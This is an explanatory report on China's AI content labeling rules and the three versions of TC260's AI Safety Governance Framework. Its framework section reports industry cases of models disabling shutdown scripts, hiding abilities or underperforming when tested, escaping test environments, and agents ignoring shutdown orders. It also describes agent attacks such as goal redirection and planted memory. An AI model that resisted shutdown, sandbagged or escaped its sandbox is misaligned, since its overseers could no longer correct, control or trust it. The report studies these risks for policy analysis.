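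The American numbers shouldn't be applied directly to China. Surveys find that people in China trust AI far more than Americans do, so a label may arouse less suspicion there, and Chinese users now see labels every day. All the images in the American study were also misleading, so it could not show whether labels reduce belief in accurate content, as they did in Lin and Zhang's experiment. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) used a label format that fits the CAC's rules, among others, and its title describes much the same pattern. The gap between belief and behavior has therefore appeared in more than one setting. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) may provide a better test. It registered a randomized experiment on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with four versions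 of an AI tag and a control group.

Official media claim a larger effect. Xinhua reported that a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect, but it did not explain how the team measured this. People might have become more skeptical anyway as AI videos spread. More skepticism also isn't always good, since people may start to doubt accurate reports from sources they don't know.

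Labeling rules may also make unlabeled fakes more convincing if viewers expect every fake to have a label. Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an AI video of himself with a luxury car in August 2025, and "old friends" called to ask for loans. He told Xinhua that nobody would have believed the video a month later, once the rules required a label. But viewers who expected a label might still have believed the video if it didn't have one.

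Labeled videos have also fooled people. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (张, 2026), a newspaper commentary from October 2026, describes a wave of AI-made boys called "Xiaohai" who wept on camera about poverty and single-parent homes. The accounts had added the required labels, and some platforms had added a warning. Older viewers bought goods from the accounts anyway, and some traveled alone by train to visit a boy who didn't exist. The commentary argues that some viewers didn't notice the labels because the words were too small, and that others didn't understand them. It calls the label a pass that lets fraud look compliant. These few cases show that accounts can follow the labeling rules and still defraud people, though they can't show how often labels fail. The CAC seems to agree that labels aren't enough, because it has begun a two-month campaign against false personas in short videos, including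 labeled ones.

### Fraud, false flags and control of speech

According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the head of the CAC's technology bureau argued that labels give the public a simple way to recognize AI content. The official also argued that disinformation and deepfake fraud violate citizens' rights, erode trust in online information and threaten social stability. For example, in August 2026 police published cases of two men who had used AI to fake videos of car crashes, as reported in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). One of them had also faked a video of a company's head to attract followers.

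Wrong labels also do harm. Platforms have a reason to flag too much, because the CAC may intervene if they miss a fake, while flagging a genuine photograph mostly annoys the person who took it. A laboratory study, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), deliberately mislabeled some faces and found that a label can affect how people process content before they have fully evaluated it. A mistaken "suspected AI" notice on a video of a real accident could therefore reduce its credibility while viewers are still deciding whether to believe it.

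A right to appeal would help, but it works best where a platform has clear rules on AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 40 popular platforms. Nearly a third had no explicit policy on AI content and relied on their general moderation rules. The researchers chose platforms with services in English and collected the policies before China's rules took effect, so the count is weak evidence about Weibo or Douyin today.

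People can also call real footage fake. In one of the August police cases, a man in Yangzhou claimed that a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. He also invented an accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Police involvement may deter people from lying about a rival's video, but it may also deter them from voicing a sincere suspicion that an official video is fake.

The broader worry is control of speech, because the CAC is also China's online censor. Wong reported in *China mandates labels for all AI-generated content* that the rules deepen government oversight of the internet. In February 2026, around the time of its action on unlabeled AI content, the CAC announced a crackdown on posts that stir up fear of marriage or having children, according to AFP's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026). The September campaign punished accounts for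 using AI to remake *Journey to the West* and other classics, which the CAC condemned for distorting the characters and chasing clicks with bizarre plots. Few viewers would mistake these videos for real footage, so a label would not have addressed the CAC's complaint.

The labeling rules don't ban any opinion, and the CAC could delete posts it objects to without them, but they make content easier to trace. The Xi'an team cited a cross-border investigation into AI-made fake news in which hidden labels helped cut the average time needed to trace responsibility from 72 hours to 12. Faster tracing helps victims of fraud, but the same method could be used on an anonymous satirist, since the service that made a video may be able to match its content number to a user's account. The September notice lists no one punished for criticizing the government, but the CAC chooses which cases to publish.

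## What does the AI Safety Governance Framework say, and how has it changed?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers far more than the labeling rules do. It lists 26 risks, including unlabeled AI content, biased training data, leaked business secrets, foreign export restrictions on chips, and AI that tries to seize control from humans.

### How the Framework works

All three versions of TC260's framework sort AI risks into classes, recommend technical measures against each class, and add governance measures such as laws, standards and safety assessments. They then give practical advice to the people who develop, deploy and use AI.

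The latest version sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks are flaws in the models, algorithms and data, and in the chips and software they run on. Application risks come from using AI carelessly or for harmful purposes. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. They include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

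TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists behavior that departs from expectations as an inherent risk, in the category of model flaws. The entry covers models that take permissions or resources without authorization, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. An example is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using tools and accounts) that ignores an order to shut down.

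A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. Some models, when ordered to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better evaluation. A third group broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems. The box doesn't name the models, but the third group of cases resembles a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, analyzed that intrusion with a Chinese model.

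An emergency stop is the technical measure that best fits the office's problem. In version 2.0, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, as quoted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under the same version's principles for trustworthy AI, humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. For governance, version 3.0 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

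According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 of the framework advises developers to make it possible to restore earlier versions of their systems, and advises operators to keep logs. With these in place, the office could stop the agent, read the logs to find out what it had done, and have the developer restore a version that behaved better.

The emergency stop works only if the agent can't tamper with it. In the first cases in the box, the models had enough access to alter their own shutdown scripts. A company would need to run the stop on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. If a model hides its abilities during testing, the company may decide that it doesn't need such precautions.

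### How the three versions differ

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Adds derivative | Keeps all three |
| Grading of risk | Only the idea of grading AI systems | Five levels, based on use, intelligence and scale | Keeps the three dimensions |
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | Could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Also covers faults in today's models |
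| Open models | Flaws can spread when developers reuse a model | Criminals can train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
| Agents and robots | No separate category | No separate category | A category for each |
| Practical advice | By type of developer, provider or user | By stage of the life cycle | By stage of the life cycle |

Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual", with more than 30 measures for the stages from research to everyday use. This slightly overstates the difference, since version 1.0 already had separate advice for developers, service providers and two groups of users. Version 1.0 also has no separate class of derivative risks, although Geopolitechs says it does. It has only two classes, and lists upheaval in employment and loss of control among the ethical risks of using AI.

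Version 2.0 put these social effects in their own class and described them in more detail. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 warned that AI could sharply reduce demand for traditional labor, weaken people's ability to learn and create independently, and make users emotionally dependent on human-like systems. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, also lists pressure on energy and other resources among the risks.

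TC260 has changed its account of how humans could lose control of AI more than almost anything else in the Framework. In 2024 it wrote of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" by gathering resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In 2025 it added that this could follow an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's principles, as The Straits Times reported. The 2026 version still treats escape from human control as a derivative risk, but its entry on model flaws describes smaller failures of control that have already happened. Engineers can test for a failure such as a model disabling a shutdown script much more easily than they can test for self-awareness.

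The preface to version 3.0 also adds a warning about AI that speeds up its own development. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of optimizing and repeatedly improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and the fifth principle of version 3.0 uses almost the same words.

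Version 2.0 mostly changed how the framework explains the weapons risk. TC260 had already warned in 2024 that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to China Daily (2025), version 2.0 explains that broad training data may contain the basic knowledge, and that some systems can also retrieve documents while answering a question. Both versions recommend keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, but this addresses only part of the risk TC260 describes, because a model could still find the same information through a retrieval tool.

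### Open models, agents and robots

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a delicate subject for TC260 because Chinese companies release many of them and the government has generally supported this. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, but they find its main countermeasure unsatisfying, which is a stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

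Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't update every copy after release. TC260 doesn't conclude that closed models are simply safer, and criticizes them because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can't easily audit those rules. Version 3.0 also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a copy of a state television interview. The interviewer called these prohibitions red lines, but they are only advice.

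Agents have four kinds of risk of their own in version 3.0:

- An agent may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials or impersonate it.
- It may misunderstand its goal, or an attacker may redirect it toward another one.
- The tools and services it calls may be compromised or return false data.
- Its memory may keep private information, or an attacker may plant false information there.

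An agent that books travel could run into all four. It might use a company card without permission, book the wrong city, accept a fake airline site as real, or save a false instruction for the next trip. An ordinary chatbot could give bad advice about the trip but couldn't spend money on it. The longest of the three appendices in TC260's version 3.0 is a framework for managing the risks of agents.

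Robots and other "embodied" AI have their own category because their mistakes can injure people directly. TC260 lists faulty perception, dangerous movements, harm in close contact with people, and failures that spread through a group of machines. For example, a warehouse robot that misreads a shadow might hit a worker, and a fault in the software that coordinates the robots could affect the whole warehouse.

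TC260 also expanded its treatment of cyberattacks. In 2024 it warned that AI could help people find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. Now it also considers agents that start an attack on their own to complete a legitimate task. In a second box, TC260 says that advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks and broken through the limits of their test environments. It warns that a model's faulty reasoning can lead to real actions when isolation and monitoring are poor.

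Even with these additions, version 3.0 calls innovation the first priority. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision with some room for error. TC260 also still treats foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why the same list of risks includes both trade disputes and models that don't follow instructions.

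### Grading one product

Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on what people use it for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The levels are meant to match the strength of the precautions to the risk.

For example, a phone agent might read its owner's messages and pay bills without asking each time. Its use is fairly risky because it handles money and private data, though less risky than controlling a power station. It rates high on intelligence because it plans and acts on its own. Its scale depends on how widely it is released. A mistake might affect a few bank accounts in a trial with 500 testers, but could affect thousands at once with 50 million users. The same software might reasonably be graded "considerable" during the trial and "major" after a national launch.

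Another assessor could defend a different grade. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. A financial regulator might set stricter conditions for the agent's payments than a telecoms regulator would for its messages. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading, which could make grades more consistent.

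### Does the Framework lead to binding rules?

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies. A company that didn't follow it might therefore find it harder to justify its conduct after an accident. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen also says that companies can win users' trust by following the framework.

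Sheehan and Singer see version 2.0 as a preview of technical standards and possibly regulations. They compare it with the voluntary AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer also think the framework's main audience is Chinese, despite the official English translations, because the CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later.

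Version 1.0 of the Framework recommended clear labels for AI content in September 2024, and the mandatory labeling standard followed in March 2025. But the duty to label dates from 2023, so the Framework can't have been the source of the policy, though it may have helped the technical work.

Training data is a similar case. Version 1.0 warns of harmful content in training data and of poor annotation (the descriptions that people add to data so that a model can learn from it). In April 2024, five months before version 1.0, TC260 had posted a draft national standard on the subject, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). So the committee was at least partly cataloguing work it had already begun.

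Human-like chatbots fit the forecast better, because TC260 warned about emotional dependence in September 2025 and a binding regulation on AI companions followed in 2026. The regulation bans virtual partner services for minors, requires parental consent for children under 14 and provides for age-specific modes, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Regulators also softened several other requirements before finalizing it. The Framework may not have caused the regulation, however. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes the rapid growth of AI companions and concern about manipulation and psychological harm, especially to minors and older adults, which could have prompted the rules without it.

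The Framework and government guidelines on AI agents may have influenced each other. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines directing developers to improve how they detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper agent behavior. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, which is close to the principle of human control in version 2.0 of the Framework. Four months later, TC260 gave agents their own category and appendix in version 3.0. A major standards body has also published a 90-page report on agent safety that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China. The May guidelines are more specific than the Framework, but as guidelines they probably create no penalties of their own.

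The Framework has therefore been a fairly good guide to the subjects Chinese regulators take up. These cases are much weaker evidence that the Framework caused regulators to act, and none of the cases involves the gravest risks.

### Does it do enough about the gravest risks?

TC260 describes catastrophic dangers in the Framework, but the box on shutdown and deception in version 3.0 sets no threshold at which a company must pause training or withhold a model, and TC260 can't impose penalties. In the Framework's opening principles, TC260 promises to study shared norms for catastrophic risks, which suggests that it doesn't yet have them.

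Testing is also incomplete, by the government's own account. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That division of work is sensible, but the outside checks will reveal little without good tests. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's guide to AI security incidents, published a week after version 2.0, doesn't explicitly address frontier risks (those from the most advanced models).

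One reply is that China's binding controls are outside the Framework. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this claim in its title, where "Mythos" refers to a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. China does require security assessments and algorithm registration for many public AI services, which gives regulators an opportunity to stop a product. But IAPP notes that the earlier AI rules, including those on generative AI, focused mainly on content safety, algorithms and data protection. A chatbot could pass a check for banned political content and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

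In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had started building a broader safety benchmark for AI models. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are common but much less serious than a model that evades human control.

The Framework sets no thresholds for the gravest risks, but regulators could put them in standards that experts can revise. That would address the objection, which the Framework's defenders could raise, that fixed thresholds would become outdated. Sheehan and Singer explain that China's AI policy community prefers standards and evaluations because technical experts can revise them quickly, without burdensome new regulations. The Framework's yearly updates support this. TC260 added categories for agents and robots as soon as they became a pressing concern,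 while the national AI law remained in the planning stage. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times. Regulators could make such an assessment compulsory for the most capable models and let TC260 update the tests each year.
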